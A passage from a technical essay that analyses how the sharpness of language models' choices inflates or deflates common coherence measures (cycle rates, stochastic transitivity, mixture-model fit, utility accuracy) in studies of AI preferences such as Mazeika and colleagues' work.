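| Ministral 3 8B | 0.098 | 0.994 | 0.824 | 0.36 | 3.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.039 | 0.994 | 0.920 | 0.16 | 4.1 |

The three least sharp models have three of the four highest IIA scores, but all three are in the worse half on the converted measure. Among the sharp models, only Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite scores well on both measures.

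Buchanan and Foster also fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to follow a chosen utility function, training three versions that were identical except for the target value of κ, which was 1, 2 or 4. The trained models had κ values of 1.001, 2.003 and 3.991, so developers can set sharpness close to whatever value they choose. Transitivity was 1.000 in all three, while the IIA index fell from 0.948 to 0.857 and then 0.496 as κ rose.

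Sharpening alone explains only part of that fall. If the distortion in utility had stayed as it was in the first version, the index would have dropped to about 0.80 at κ = 4. The actual score of 0.496 implies that the distortion grew from about 0.10 to 0.28 points of return. Buchanan and Foster suggest that a larger κ makes the model more sensitive to the content of each option, so adding an option changes how it values the others. Training for sharper choices can evidently have side effects that lowering the temperature would not have.

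The reflexivity index has the same form as the IIA index, with κ/τ in the exponent. Buchanan and Foster note that models with low reflexivity also tend to have low IIA scores, and suspect that sensitivity to position causes both. Sharpness alone would also lower both scores, so the pattern is weaker evidence for a common cause than it seems.

### Decisiveness and completeness

Completeness allows indifference, so it does not require a model to be decisive. A model that splits 50-50 between two options it values equally satisfies completeness, even though its decisiveness on that pair is zero. Mazeika and colleagues treat decisiveness as a sign of completeness, which in effect counts indifference as a gap in the preferences.

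The reflexivity test offers a model the same portfolio twice, under the letters A and B, so the only sensible answer is 50-50. Nine of the twelve models scored below 0.1, which means the favoured letter received more than 95% of the probability on average. A researcher who measured decisiveness on these questions in a single presentation order would find what looked like very strong preferences between identical portfolios. The fault matters little in practice here, since either letter leads to the same portfolio, but it shows that a decisive answer need not express a preference between the options.

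Textbook coherence even requires some indecision. If the researchers gradually improve a portfolio until the model prefers it to b, continuity requires a point where the model is indifferent between the two. A model that gave near-certain answers on every pair, however similar the options, would have to jump from one answer to the opposite one after a tiny change in the portfolio's return.

An even split doesn't always mean the model is indifferent, though. A model that always picks the option labelled A also appears to split 50-50 when researchers average over both presentation orders. The model may also be unable to compare the two options, which would be real incompleteness. Slightly improving one option can help distinguish these cases. A model that was indifferent between x and y should lean towards the improved x, even if only a little when its sharpness is low. If it can't compare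 them, a small improvement may make no difference.

Average decisiveness also depends on the list of options. A list full of close substitutes will produce many choices near 50-50, while almost any model will look decisive on a list that mixes trivial gifts with catastrophes. Comparing the decisiveness of models therefore requires giving them the same options, and even then the measure combines sharpness with how far apart each model rates those options.

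Buchanan and Foster use "completeness" in yet another sense, to mean staying within the offered letters. Llama 3.1 70B scores 0.758 on their index because about a quarter of its probability goes to tokens other than A and B. The score reflects how well the model follows the reply format and gives little evidence of whether it can compare the portfolios.

### Strong leanings between arbitrary words

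Wang and colleagues treat decisiveness as the strength of a model's preferences. This reading is hard to apply to choices between ordinary words. Alonso (2026), in *Arbitrary Choices Are Not Random*, asked 42 models to choose one of two words, such as "river" or "forest", with no purpose given and no right answer. The study used 30 pairs, each in both orders, with ten repetitions per condition at a temperature of 0.7. Half of the trials began with a short sentence meant to prime one of the words. The study obtained 48,316 usable replies.

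Without such a sentence, the models chose "sweet" over "bitter" in 90.6% of replies, "smooth" over "rough" in 88.3% and "fast" over "slow" in 86.5%. These figures combine both orders, so position does not explain them, although it did have a large effect. The first word won 67.5% of the time once the order was balanced. The models also do not just pick the more common word, which won in only 19 of the 30 pairs. Differences in frequency explained about 6% of the variation.

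A single incidental sentence was enough to reverse these leanings, though they would still count as preferences on a strict revealed-preference view, whether or not anything depends on the answer. After a sentence about black coffee, the share choosing "bitter" rose from 10.1% to 99.8%, and after one about an old rope, the share choosing "rough" rose from 11.7% to 100%. A sentence about a bakery case, which Alonso had expected to favour "sweet", instead cut that word's share from 90.3% to 38.3%.

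Alonso says the results are not evidence of belief, intent or moral preference. The percentages also pool many models, and ten repetitions are too few to estimate any one model's choice probability for a given pair precisely. Still, a pooled share of 90% for a pair like "sweet" and "bitter" requires most of the models to lean heavily the same way. Giving the same answer nine times in ten to a question about saving lives therefore isn't enough by itself to show a strong value. Almost all the words appear in only one pair, so the choices form no triples in which transitivity could hold or fail, and even very decisive choices wouldn't show coherence.

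### Whether less noise is itself more coherence

Someone could accept all of this and still object to calling sharpness a confound, because a model acts through its sampled answers. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) point out in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* that a user receives only one response, so an average over many responses can hide variation that matters to that user. On this view, if a sharper model contradicts itself less, it is more coherent in the relevant sense.

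The money pump shows that the gain can be real. Suppose an agent holds c, and a trader offers it swaps for a fee too small to affect its choices, repeating each offer until the agent accepts. The trader wants to move the agent from c to b, from b to a, and then back to c. Both opening models prefer a to b to c, so the last swap succeeds only when the model picks its less preferred option. The trader needs about six offers on average to complete the cycle with the 60% model, and about 102 with the 99% model. Sharpening therefore makes the agent about 17 times harder to exploit without changing its ranking.

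But this benefit depends on the model having a transitive ranking. Suppose instead that it has a majority cycle, favouring a over b, b over c, and c over a. If it chooses the favoured option 60% of the time in each pair, the trader needs an average of five offers to lead it once around the cycle, compared with about three at 99%. Sharpening makes this agent easier to exploit because it makes the mistaken trades more reliably.

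A related disagreement arose over *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026). The paper divides a model's error into bias (a consistent tendency towards the wrong answer) and variance (inconsistency between samples). It calls the share of error due to variance "error-incoherence", and usually estimates it from at least 30 samples per question. Across multiple-choice, coding and safety tasks, this share rose as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. The distinction matters because a model that fails at random calls for different precautions from one that consistently pursues the wrong goal.

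*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* objects that a broken model that always gives the same answer would count as extremely coherent, and that a highly capable model could count as very incoherent if its few remaining errors were random. One of the researchers behind the paper agreed that the term had caused confusion and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" instead, which is a better name for what they measured. A model that goes from giving a wrong answer 60% of the time to giving it 99% of the time scores better on error-incoherence but is less accurate. The measure also needs a correct answer, as Hägele and colleagues note, and a choice between a kayak and lower global poverty does not have one in the way a science question does.

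By contrast, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, define coherence in a way that removes the effect of noise. They gave six models a description of a person's preferences and asked for two kinds of dollar estimate about flights, apartments and hotels: the most the person would pay for an item, and how much the price of one offer would have to change to make the person indifferent between it and another. If the person would pay $300 for one room and $350 for another, the answers about the pair should imply a difference of $50.

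Ford and colleagues require this to hold on average, not on every call. They treat each answer as the sum of the value implied by the best-fitting utility function, a persistent discrepancy, and random noise. Repeating the question averages out the noise but leaves the discrepancy. They found large persistent discrepancies, especially between the two kinds of question. These findings concern preferences that a model attributes to somebody else, so they are only indirect evidence about a model's own preferences. But the same definition can be applied to those, and by this standard a model that gives the same answer every time can still be highly inconsistent.

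The two sides are answering different questions. Someone deciding whether to let a model trade on their behalf should care about its sampled behaviour at the temperature they will use, and sharpness can be a real improvement there. Mazeika and colleagues' claim that models have value systems is about the structure behind the answers, and sharpening does not change that structure.

The second view assumes that the randomness is noise around a stable ranking, which may be wrong. Chawla and colleagues tested seven open-weight models on jokes, moral dilemmas and two kinds of factual comparison, and in nearly every case rejected the hypothesis of a single ranking plus independent noise. They propose that a model may have several coherent rankings and use different ones on different occasions. Suppose a model uses the orders abc, bca and cab equally often. It will choose a over b, b over c, and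 c over a, each two thirds of the time. Multiplying the log-odds of these choices by a large factor would make all three nearly certain, so the model's choices would form a cycle even though each ranking it uses is coherent.

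## What sharper choices do to each coherence score

Premise 2 is that the usual coherence scores rise when choices become less random, even if the ranking stays fixed. To test it, take a set of choice probabilities, multiply every log-odds gap by the same number k, and work out each score again. A choice probability p becomes

p^k / (p^k + (1−p)^k),

so k = 5.4 turns a 60% choice into a 90% choice, and k = 11.3 turns it into a 99% choice. No majority changes sides, so any change in a score comes from sharpness alone. The premise turns out to be true of some scores and false of others. For several, the answer depends on whether the model had a ranking to begin with.

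### Sampled cycle rates

If the answers are independent, the sampled cycle rate is the sum of the probabilities of the two possible cycles:

p(a,b) p(b,c) p(c,a) + p(b,a) p(c,b) p(a,c).

Suppose the majorities follow the ranking abc, and the model picks the favoured option with probability p in every pair. Then p(c,a) is 1−p, and the formula reduces to p(1−p). If the majorities instead form a cycle, with the same probability p in every pair, the formula becomes p³ + (1−p)³.

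| Probability of the favoured option | Cycle rate, majorities follow a ranking | Cycle rate, majorities form a cycle |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 25% | 25% |
| 0.6 | 24% | 28% |
| 0.9 | 9% | 73% |
| 0.99 | 1% | 97% |

Sharpening makes the ranked model look more coherent, as premise 2 says, and makes the cyclic model look much less coherent.

Sharper choices magnify whatever ranking or cycle a model already has, but they do not create a ranking, so a model without one gains no coherence on average. A model that picks each answer by coin flip produces cycles 25% of the time. A model that always gives the same answer to a question, but whose answers were assigned at random, also averages 25% across many triples, because three pairs allow eight patterns of answers and two of those are cycles. (*Female mate choice in convict cichlids is transitive*, a study of fish, uses the same count for its chance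 level.) The average is 25% at every level of sharpness in between. If the model gives its favored answer to each question with probability p, the cycle rate is p(1−p) when its favored answers form one of the six patterns without a cycle and 1−3p(1−p) when they form one of the two cycles, and p cancels out of the average.

Real models may have majority cycles in some triples and not in others. If the share of triples with a majority cycle is c, and every choice has the same sharpness, the overall rate is

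p(1−p) + c(1 − 4p(1−p)).

The cycle rate is 25% for a model that chooses at random, and it moves towards c, the share of triples with majority cycles, as choices sharpen. If c is below 25%, sharper choices lower the rate and so improve the score. A model with no majority cycles that picks its favourites 60% of the time scores 24%, while a model with majority cycles in a tenth of its triples that picks its favourites 99% of the time scores 10.6%. Comparing cycle rates would wrongly rank the second model as more coherent, even though it is the only one with majority cycles.

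A very low cycle rate is still informative. A triple with a majority cycle produces sampled cycles at least 25% of the time, whatever the individual probabilities, so an overall rate of 1% means that fewer than 4% of the triples can have a majority cycle. Sharp choices that followed no ranking could not produce such a low rate. An intermediate rate, such as 10%, can't separate the two contributions.

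The table assumes equal gaps. When the gaps are unequal, sharpening can at first raise the cycle rate. If a model picks a over b and b over c 61% of the time each, and a over c 50.2% of the time, its sampled cycle rate is 26%. Multiplying the gaps by five gives probabilities of 90%, 90% and 51%, and the rate rises to 40%, although the majority choices still follow the order abc. The rate rises because the two choices with wide gaps become nearly certain while the third stays close to a coin toss. It falls towards zero only after much more sharpening. Under the Bradley-Terry model, sharpening always lowers the rate, because the gap between a and c is the sum of the other two.

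Studies differ in which choices they count. Mazeika and colleagues refer to cycles "in sampled preferences", which suggests they use something close to the formula above. Wang and colleagues use observed choices instead of those predicted by a fitted utility model. Such a model can't have majority cycles, so a rate based on its predictions would reflect only noise.

An older objection to counting cycles is that the count depends on where the inconsistencies lie as well as how many there are. This would be true even of a model that never gave a random answer. *Transitivity of Preferences* (Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, 2011), a review of research on people and animals, gives the example of someone who prefers larger numbers to smaller ones among the integers from 0 to 101, with a single exception. If they prefer 0 to 2, their preferences contain one cycle. If they instead prefer 0 to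 101, their preferences contain 100 cycles, although in both cases they are one reversed pair away from a perfect ranking.

### Majority cycles when there are few answers

Since sharpening changes no majority, it can't create or remove a majority cycle, or alter the transitivity, monotonicity and continuity indices that Buchanan and Foster applied to portfolio choices. (Their transitivity index covers only triples in which the first two comparisons point the same way, so a model with random majorities would average 0.5 on it.)

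But researchers often have to estimate the majorities from a few answers. If a model picks x over y 60% of the time and answers ten times, y gets the majority 17% of the time and the two tie 20% of the time. If the model picks x 90% of the time, y gets the majority in about one in 7,000 sets of ten answers, and the two tie in about one in 670.

These errors produce false cycles. The 60% model in the opening example has a perfect ranking. If we estimate each of its majorities from ten answers and settle ties by coin toss, each estimate is right 73% of the time, and about 20% of triples appear to have a majority cycle, only slightly fewer than the 24% from single answers. Treating ties as indifference lowers this to 8%. For a model at 90%, false cycles almost disappear under either rule. So at ten answers per pair, this score also improves with sharpness when the underlying ranking is perfect.

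Errors can also hide real cycles. Suppose a model's true majority choices form a cycle, and the model makes each of those choices 60% of the time. Ten answers per pair then reveal the cycle only 41% of the time, with ties broken by a coin toss. If the model makes each majority choice 90% of the time, ten answers per pair reveal the cycle more than 99% of the time.

Psychologists have also run into this problem. In an influential 1969 experiment, Amos Tversky had eight people compare five gambles, 20 times for each pair, and concluded from their majority choices that some of the people had intransitive preferences. Regenwetter and colleagues recount that a 1985 reanalysis found only one of the violations statistically significant. They warn that such tests can have very high false-alarm rates in small samples when choice probabilities are close to one half. Some of Tversky's gambles were so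 alike that people might well have been nearly indifferent between them.

*A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity* (2026) instead uses the null hypothesis that the majorities are not transitive, so a model is declared coherent only if the data provide enough evidence to reject that hypothesis. Sharpness still affects the result. With the same number of answers per pair, a 99% model would pass far more easily than a 60% model with the same ranking, because its majorities are easier to establish.

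Wasson and colleagues avoided sampling error by reading the probabilities of the two possible replies directly from the models. Sharpening therefore cannot change the results of their lenient test, but it can change those of their strict test, which has a 90% threshold. Multiplying all the gaps by a large enough number pushes every majority above 90%, so any set of choices that passes the lenient test then passes the strict one too, unless it contains an exact tie. Across the five models, 36 of 60 sets passed the lenient test and 8 passed the strict one. Sharpening alone could therefore raise the number of sets that pass the strict test from 8 to 36 without changing the order of any two options.

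Sharper choices could not raise the number of consistent sets above 36, because the other 24 have no consistent order at any sharpness. Determinism could not account for the 36 either. Each set had seven violations of moral principles, compared in 21 pairs. Of the 2,097,152 possible patterns of majorities over 21 pairs, only 5,040 (0.24%) follow a single ranking, so random but deterministic answers would almost never pass. A test on one triple is much easier to pass by luck, since random answers pass it three times in four.

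### How well utilities predict the choices

If researchers test fitted utilities on single answers, no predictor can be expected to do better than always picking the more likely option. The expected accuracy of this strategy is the average of max(p, 1−p). In the opening example, that is 60% for the first model, barely better than chance, and 99% for the second, even though both models have the same ranking.

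Sharpening raises this kind of accuracy even when there is no ranking to find. If the majorities form a cycle, a ranking can agree with at most two of the three. The best ranking's accuracy is then (1+p)/3, which rises from 53% at p = 0.6 to 66% at p = 0.99. It can't exceed two thirds, so a cyclic model would never look perfectly coherent, but sharpening would make it look more coherent.

Mazeika and colleagues instead label each pair with the option the model picked more often and test the utilities against these labels. If the labels came from exact probabilities, the best possible score would be 100% however sharp the choices were. With a limited number of answers, some labels are wrong. If every choice is 60-40, labels based on 20 answers, ten in each presentation order, match the true majority about 81% of the time, counting half the ties as right, so a perfect set of utilities would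 score about 81%. If every choice is 90-10, it would score almost 100%. The effect is largest for pairs of options with similar utilities, and the paper's procedure concentrates on such pairs.

Log loss is a finer measure of fit. It penalizes a forecast by the negative logarithm of the probability that it gave to the answer that occurred. If the true probability is p and the forecast is q, the expected loss is

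−p ln q − (1−p) ln(1−q),

which is lowest when q = p. At that point it equals the entropy of the choice, here in units of nats because the logarithm is natural. The lowest possible log loss over a set of questions is therefore the average entropy of the answers. It is 0.673 nats at 60% and 0.056 at 99%, whereas predicting 50-50 every time costs 0.693. Much of the difference in log loss between two models can come from how random their answers are, even if the utilities describe both equally well.

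Unlike accuracy, log loss does not improve when a model with cyclic preferences makes sharper choices. If the majorities form a cycle and all three are equally strong, the best-fitting Bradley-Terry utilities are equal because no option stands out as better. The fitted model therefore predicts 50-50 for every pair, and its loss stays at 0.693 nats however sharp the choices are. The lowest achievable loss is the entropy of the choices, which falls as they sharpen, so the gap between the two grows from 0.02 nats when the majorities are 60% to 0.64 nats when they are 99%.

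Accuracy needs to be measured on pairs held out from the fit. If a deterministic model's answers are randomly assigned, the fitted pairs carry no information about the others, so held-out accuracy should average 50%. Accuracy on the fitted pairs can still be very high. With three options, a ranking can match all three answers in six of the eight possible patterns and two of the three in the other two, for an average of 92%. This average falls as the number of options grows, because a single ranking then has to match many more pairs.

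Sharp choices also remove information about how strongly a model prefers one option to another. Suppose a model has utilities of 20, 10 and 0 for a, b and c, on a scale where the difference between two utilities is the log-odds of choosing the higher one. If asked about each pair ten times, it will almost certainly choose the same option every time. So will a model with utilities of 100, 10 and 0. The data from the two models would then be identical, so they can't show that a is much further ahead of b in the second model.

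Statisticians call this complete separation. For any utilities that put the options in the right order, doubling all of them makes the observed answers more probable. The likelihood therefore has no maximum, and the estimates would grow without limit if nothing stopped them. Researchers usually stop them by adding a regularizer, a penalty on large values, to the fit. If the penalty is λ/2 times the sum of the squared utilities and each pair has ten unanimous answers, the fitted gap between a and b is 1.8 when λ = 1, 3.4 when λ = 0.1 and 5.2 when λ = 0.01. In all three cases, the fitted utility of b is exactly halfway between those of a and c for both of the models just described.

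The fit still recovers the order of the options, so held-out accuracy may still be excellent, but the regularizer determines the distances between them. This affects any result that relies on distances, such as Mazeika and colleagues' comparison of a lottery's utility with the average utility of its outcomes. Separation is less of a problem if the list contains options that are close in value, since pairs with mixed answers constrain the scale. But if every answer favours one group of options over another, as might happen with gifts and catastrophes, the data still put no upper limit on the distance between the groups.

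### Weak, moderate and strong stochastic transitivity

The lenient test that Wasson and colleagues used is called weak stochastic transitivity. It requires p(x,z) to be at least one half whenever p(x,y) and p(y,z) both are. *Is Complexity the Problem?* (2026), a paper on random choice, also describes two stricter conditions for the same cases. Strong stochastic transitivity requires p(x,z) to be at least as large as the larger of p(x,y) and p(y,z), while moderate stochastic transitivity requires it to be at least as large as the smaller, with a slightly stricter rule for ties.

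The intuition behind the strong condition is that if x beats y and y beats z, then x and z are further apart than either of the other pairs, so the choice between them should be the easiest. A model that picks a over b 55% of the time, b over c 55% and a over c 52% satisfies the weak condition but fails the other two, because 52% is below 55%.

All three conditions depend only on which gaps are positive and which are larger than others. Multiplying all the gaps by the same positive number changes neither, so a model that passes a condition at one level of sharpness passes it at every level. *Irrational behavior in C. elegans arises from asymmetric modulatory effects*, a study of odour choices in worms, describes this independence of scale as an advantage, but notes that such tests ignore how strong the preferences are. Regenwetter and colleagues similarly object that the weak condition treats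 a probability of 0.500001 the same as a probability of one. Ignoring strength is a fault when measuring how strongly somebody prefers something, but desirable when comparing the rankings of models that differ in sharpness.

The size of a violation, however, can rise and then fall as choices sharpen, even if the ranking and the relative sizes of the gaps stay the same. Chawla and colleagues measure how far p(x,z) falls short of the larger of the other two probabilities, count cases with no shortfall as zero, and average over triples. For the triple just described, the shortfall is 0.03. If the gaps are ten times as wide, the probabilities become 88%, 88% and 69%, and the shortfall rises to 0.19. At 50 times the original width, it drops to 0.02, because all three probabilities are close to one. Comparing the raw averages of two models would therefore be misleading, but Chawla and colleagues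 compare each model with a simulated benchmark fitted to its own choices.

Their conclusion that no single ranking with noise can explain the choices depends on their definition of random utility models. They define these as models in which every option has the same distribution of noise, and all such models satisfy strong stochastic transitivity. The Thurstonian model of Mazeika and colleagues, however, gives each option its own variance, so it can violate strong transitivity even though its mean utilities form a single ranking. For example, if a, b and c have mean utilities of 2, 1 and 0, and variances of 0.5, 0.5 and 8.5, the model picks a over b 84% of the time but a over c only 75%, because c's utility varies so much.

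Moderate transitivity holds in every Thurstonian model with independent noise. The difference in means between a and c is the sum of the other two differences, and the combined spread for a and c, √(σ²(a) + σ²(c)), is never more than the sum of the other two spreads. The ratio of difference to spread for a and c is therefore at least as large as the smaller of the other two ratios. So a violation of moderate transitivity, such as the 55%, 55% and 52% triple, would be better evidence against a single noisy ranking than a violation of strong transitivity.

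### Rankings that change from one answer to the next

So far, an answer against the majority has counted as a departure from the model's ranking, but it could also come from a different ranking. In the mixture model of transitive preference, the chooser draws a ranking at random from a fixed probability distribution each time it answers. The choice probability p(x,y) is then the total probability of the rankings that place x above y.

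This implies a constraint that a researcher can check. No ranking can put x above y, y above z and z above x all at once, so at most two of these three statements are true on any occasion. Their probabilities therefore can't add up to more than two. Replacing p(z,x) with 1−p(x,z) gives the triangle inequality,

p(x,y) + p(y,z) − p(x,z) ≤ 1.

With up to five options, choices fit the mixture model if and only if this holds for every ordered triple. With more options, further conditions apply. For their seven moral principles, Wasson and colleagues used a program to search directly for a mixture of the 5,040 possible rankings that would reproduce the probabilities.

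Regenwetter and colleagues explain the mixture model with an example of two academic advisors who choose where to meet their students. The example shows that choices can satisfy the triangle inequality without having transitive majorities, and the reverse. One advisor picks the place closest to where she has been teaching that day, which gives her three rankings that she uses equally often, like the model with the orders abc, bca and cab. Her majorities form a cycle, each at two thirds, but the triangle inequality holds. The other advisor chooses location A over B 90% of the time, B over C 90% and A over C 70%. His majorities are transitive, but 0.9 + 0.9 − 0.7 is 1.1, which is above the inequality's limit of 1, so no mixture of rankings could have produced his choices.

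On this basis, Regenwetter and colleagues argue that the evidence for intransitive preferences in people is weak. They repeated Tversky's experiment with 18 students, three sets of five options and 20 choices per pair. Of the 54 resulting sets of choices, only two violated the mixture model significantly, and both came from the same student. Counting cycles would have given a very different result. One student's choices fitted the model perfectly, even though 49 of 200 triples of single answers were cyclic, about as many as coin flips would produce. The two sets that violated the model significantly had fewer cyclic triples, 29 and 46. *Individuals with ventromedial frontal damage display unstable but transitive preferences* applies the same test to people with brain damage. As its title suggests, the test allows preferences to be transitive even when they are unstable.

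But a coin-flipper also passes this test. Its probabilities give 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.5 = 0.5, and a chooser who draws every possible ranking equally often would behave the same way. If every choice probability lies between one third and two thirds, no three of them can add up to more than two, so the triangle inequality holds automatically. With five options or fewer, a model can therefore pass by being indecisive, even if all its majority preferences belong to cycles.

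The mixture model test is strict for decisive choosers but lenient for random ones. Regenwetter and colleagues could reply that it is demanding overall. With five options, only 5% of all possible sets of choice probabilities satisfy the model, compared with 12% for weak stochastic transitivity, according to *Benchmarking the rationality of AI decision making using the transitivity axiom*. In Regenwetter and colleagues' simulations, with 20 answers per pair, the test correctly rejected the model 77% of the time when the true probabilities lay outside it. But they drew those probabilities evenly from the space outside the model, and such draws will rarely put all ten pairs close to 50-50.

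Sharpening can therefore turn a pass into a failure. In the triple with probabilities of 0.55, 0.55 and 0.52, the left side of the inequality is 0.58, which is below 1. If every gap is ten times as wide, the probabilities are 0.88, 0.88 and 0.69, and the left side is 1.07. The excess over 1 peaks at about 0.14 when the gaps are 17 times as wide, then shrinks to 0.02 at 50 times and 0.0003 at 100 times. The model still fails at any finite width beyond this, but detecting so small a violation would take an unrealistic number of answers. In the limit, the choices follow the ranking abc with certainty, and the model passes because this is a mixture of one ranking.

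Rearranging the inequality shows why. It requires the chance of picking c over a to be no greater than the chance of picking b over a plus the chance of picking c over b. Sharpening shrinks all three chances, and the one with the narrowest gap shrinks most slowly. If the gap between a and c is the narrowest, the chance of picking c over a eventually exceeds the sum of the other two, and the inequality fails. If that gap is at least as wide as one of the others, the inequality holds at every level of sharpness. Apart from the rule for ties, this condition on the gap is the same as moderate transitivity. So when the majorities follow a ranking, the triples that sharpening can push out of the mixture model are those that violate moderate transitivity.

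Majority cycles, by contrast, can start to violate the mixture model as choices sharpen. If a model picks a over b, b over c, and c over a, each 60% of the time, the three probabilities add up to 1.8 and the mixture model fits. Once the gaps are more than 1.7 times as wide, each probability exceeds two thirds, so the sum exceeds two and the mixture model fails. Further sharpening increases the violation as the sum approaches three.

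Averaging has something like the opposite effect. When two sets of choices disagree, their average is closer to 50-50, and the average of sets that fit the mixture model always fits it too. Wasson and colleagues found that only 13 of 60 sets fitted the mixture model, but when they averaged each language model's 12 sets, four of the five averages did, including Gemini's, although none of its 12 sets had fitted. Averaging can change the result of a majority test in either direction. Wasson and colleagues give an example with three pairs (xy, yz and xz), where the probabilities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.9 in one set and 0.2, 0.9 and 0 in another. Each set follows a ranking, but the averages are 0.55, 0.75 and 0.45, which form a majority cycle. A study that pools different questions before testing may therefore report a mixture of rankings, or a cycle, that was not in any of the original sets.

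### Which scores rise and which fall

For several common scores, Premise 2 holds on the condition that the model's majorities already follow a ranking, or mostly do. When the majorities form cycles, sharper choices usually expose the cycles instead of hiding them. Decisiveness and accuracy on single answers improve in both cases. The results of tests that depend only on majorities or on the order of the gaps don't change, provided that the researcher knows the choice probabilities exactly. The indices for reflexivity and the independence of irrelevant alternatives get worse, as the portfolio experiment showed.

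The table shows how each score changes when every log-odds gap is multiplied by the same number above one. "Better" means the score moves in the direction that researchers read as more coherent. The cycles column describes three options whose majorities form a cycle and are equally strong.

| Score | Majorities follow a ranking | Majorities form a cycle |
|---|---|---|
| Decisiveness | Better | Better |
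| Sampled cycle rate | Better in the end, sometimes after getting worse | Worse |
| Majority cycles, exact probabilities | No change | No change |
| Majority cycles, few answers | Better | Worse |
| One order followed at least 90% of the time | Better | No change (always fails) |
| Best accuracy on single answers | Better, up to 100% | Better, up to 67% |
| Best accuracy on exact majority labels | No change | No change |
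| Log loss of fitted utilities | Better | No change |
| Weak, moderate or strong transitivity, pass or fail | No change | No change |
| Average shortfall from strong transitivity | No change at zero if the condition holds; otherwise worse, then better | Worse |
| Fit to the mixture model | No change if moderate transitivity holds; otherwise can get worse, then better | No change up to two thirds, then worse |
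| Reflexivity and irrelevant-alternatives indices | Worse if there is any distortion | Worse if there is any distortion |

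## Do larger models have more coherent preferences or only sharper ones?

Premise 3 of the argument is that published comparisons between models do not correct for sharpness. In the best-known comparison, Mazeika and colleagues found that coherence scores improve as models become more capable, and concluded that value systems emerge with scale. Their data are good evidence that capable models have a preference ranking, but much weaker evidence that the ranking becomes more orderly as models grow.

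### Three trends with capability

The study covers 500 outcomes, 18 open-weight models and 5 proprietary ones. Mazeika and colleagues used 8,965 pairs of outcomes, about 7% of all possible pairs, and chose them in rounds. In the first round, they compared every outcome with two others picked at random. After each round, they refitted the utilities and added at most 500 new pairs, mainly ones with close estimated utilities whose outcomes had appeared in few comparisons.

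The Thurstonian fit has 1,000 parameters, a mean and a variance for each outcome. The separate variances let the fit describe outcomes that the language model judges erratically. But whatever the variances, the fit predicts that the outcome with the higher mean will win more than half the time, so held-out accuracy tests only the order of the means.

The measure of capability is accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in academic and professional subjects. Average confidence is the share of answers that go to a model's more frequent choice in each pair, so it measures decisiveness on a scale that starts at 50%. It rises with MMLU accuracy (a correlation of r = 0.87), as does held-out accuracy (r = 0.76), while the logarithm of the cycle rate falls (r = −0.79).

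According to the main text, the largest models have cycle rates below 1%, but GPT-4o, one of the most capable models in the study, has a rate of about 2.5% (a base-10 logarithm of −1.61). GPT-4o's average confidence is 90.3% and its accuracy is 92.0%.

### How the study counts cycles and labels pairs

How sharpness affects a cycle rate depends on whether researchers look for cycles in single answers or in majority answers. Both versions of the paper refer to an appendix for the method, but that appendix covers robustness checks in the February 2025 version and limitations in the later conference version. The clearest description of the method is a caption that mentions cycles "in sampled preferences", which suggests single answers.

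The conference version also reports an average confidence of 58.7% for an artificial model that flips a coin between A and B. In 20 fair coin flips, the more frequent side comes up 58.8% of the time on average, so the confidence score evidently comes from the raw answers, and a model with no preferences scores about 59%.

The coin-flipper's cycle rate is harder to explain. Its logarithm is −0.484, which corresponds to a rate of 33%, but coin flips should form cycles 25% of the time, both in single answers and in majorities with ties broken at random. The sample of triples may have been small, or the count may let some ties complete a cycle. The rate was probably not calculated from the fitted utilities, because every Thurstonian model satisfies moderate transitivity and so could not produce a rate above 25%.

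Mazeika and colleagues measure accuracy by comparing the fitted utilities with the model's choices after "thresholding to hard labels". They don't give the threshold, but it is presumably one half, so each label is the model's majority choice. The test pairs are a random sample, so they include fewer close calls than the pairs used for fitting, which makes their labels more reliable.

### Decisive choices that follow no ranking

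Mazeika and colleagues report that larger models are more decisive, but they add that it "remains unclear whether the resulting preferences are coherent or merely random arrangements". They respond with the cycle and accuracy tests, which address this particular concern well.

If a model's answers were fixed but had no pattern, its cycle rate would still be about 25% and its held-out accuracy about 50%. GPT-4o is far from both figures. If its 2.5% is a sampled cycle rate, at most about a tenth of its triples can contain a majority cycle. Mazeika and colleagues note more generally that random choices over a large set of outcomes are extremely unlikely to be even approximately transitive.

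The coin-flipper is a less useful control. It differs from GPT-4o both in having no ranking and in answering at random, so comparing them can't show how much each difference matters. Isolating the effect of sharpness would require a control that has a perfect ranking but follows it loosely.

### What a fixed ranking would score at each level of sharpness

Such a control is easy to work out on paper. Suppose that the utilities of the options follow a normal distribution, and that each answer adds normal noise of a fixed size to the difference between two utilities. Let t be the standard deviation of the utility differences divided by that of the noise. The average confidence is then

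1/2 + arctan(t)/π.

For the cycle rate, take a random triple and consider the three noisy differences: a minus b, b minus c, and c minus a. The answers form a cycle when all three are positive or all three are negative. The differences are jointly normal, and any two of them have a correlation of −t²/(2(1+t²)), because each utility appears in two differences with opposite signs. The standard formula for three normal variables having the same sign gives

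cycle rate = 1/4 − (3/2π) arcsin( t²/(2(1+t²)) ).

The table applies these formulas to a model whose ranking is perfect in every row. The last column shows the approximate accuracy of the true utilities when each label is the majority answer out of 20 and half the ties count as correct.

| Average confidence | Sampled cycle rate | Best accuracy on majority labels |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 23% | 77% |
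| 70% | 17% | 88% |
| 80% | 9% | 94% |
| 90% | 2.6% | 97% |
| 95% | 0.7% | 99% |

Sharpening alone lowers this model's cycle rate from close to that of coin flips to below 1%. The cycle rates plotted in the paper span about the same range, from roughly 25% to 1%.

At GPT-4o's average confidence of 90.3%, the formula gives a cycle rate of about 2.5%, the same as its actual rate. The match is this close partly by luck. Real utilities need not follow a normal distribution, the average confidence depends on which pairs the study selected, and the coin-flipper's 33% shows that the published count doesn't quite follow this formula. Still, GPT-4o's cycles are about as frequent as noise around a perfect ranking would make them. This supports the claim that GPT-4o has a ranking, but it also means that a weaker model could have an equally good ranking and a cycle rate several times as high.

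Sharpness explains less of the accuracy scores. GPT-4o's 92.0% is about five points below the 97% attainable with a perfect ranking, so noisy labels do not explain all the errors. Either the fitted utilities are imprecise or some of GPT-4o's choices depart from a single ranking. But the highest attainable accuracy rises by 20 points between the first and fourth rows of the table, so much of an upward trend in accuracy could also come from sharper choices.

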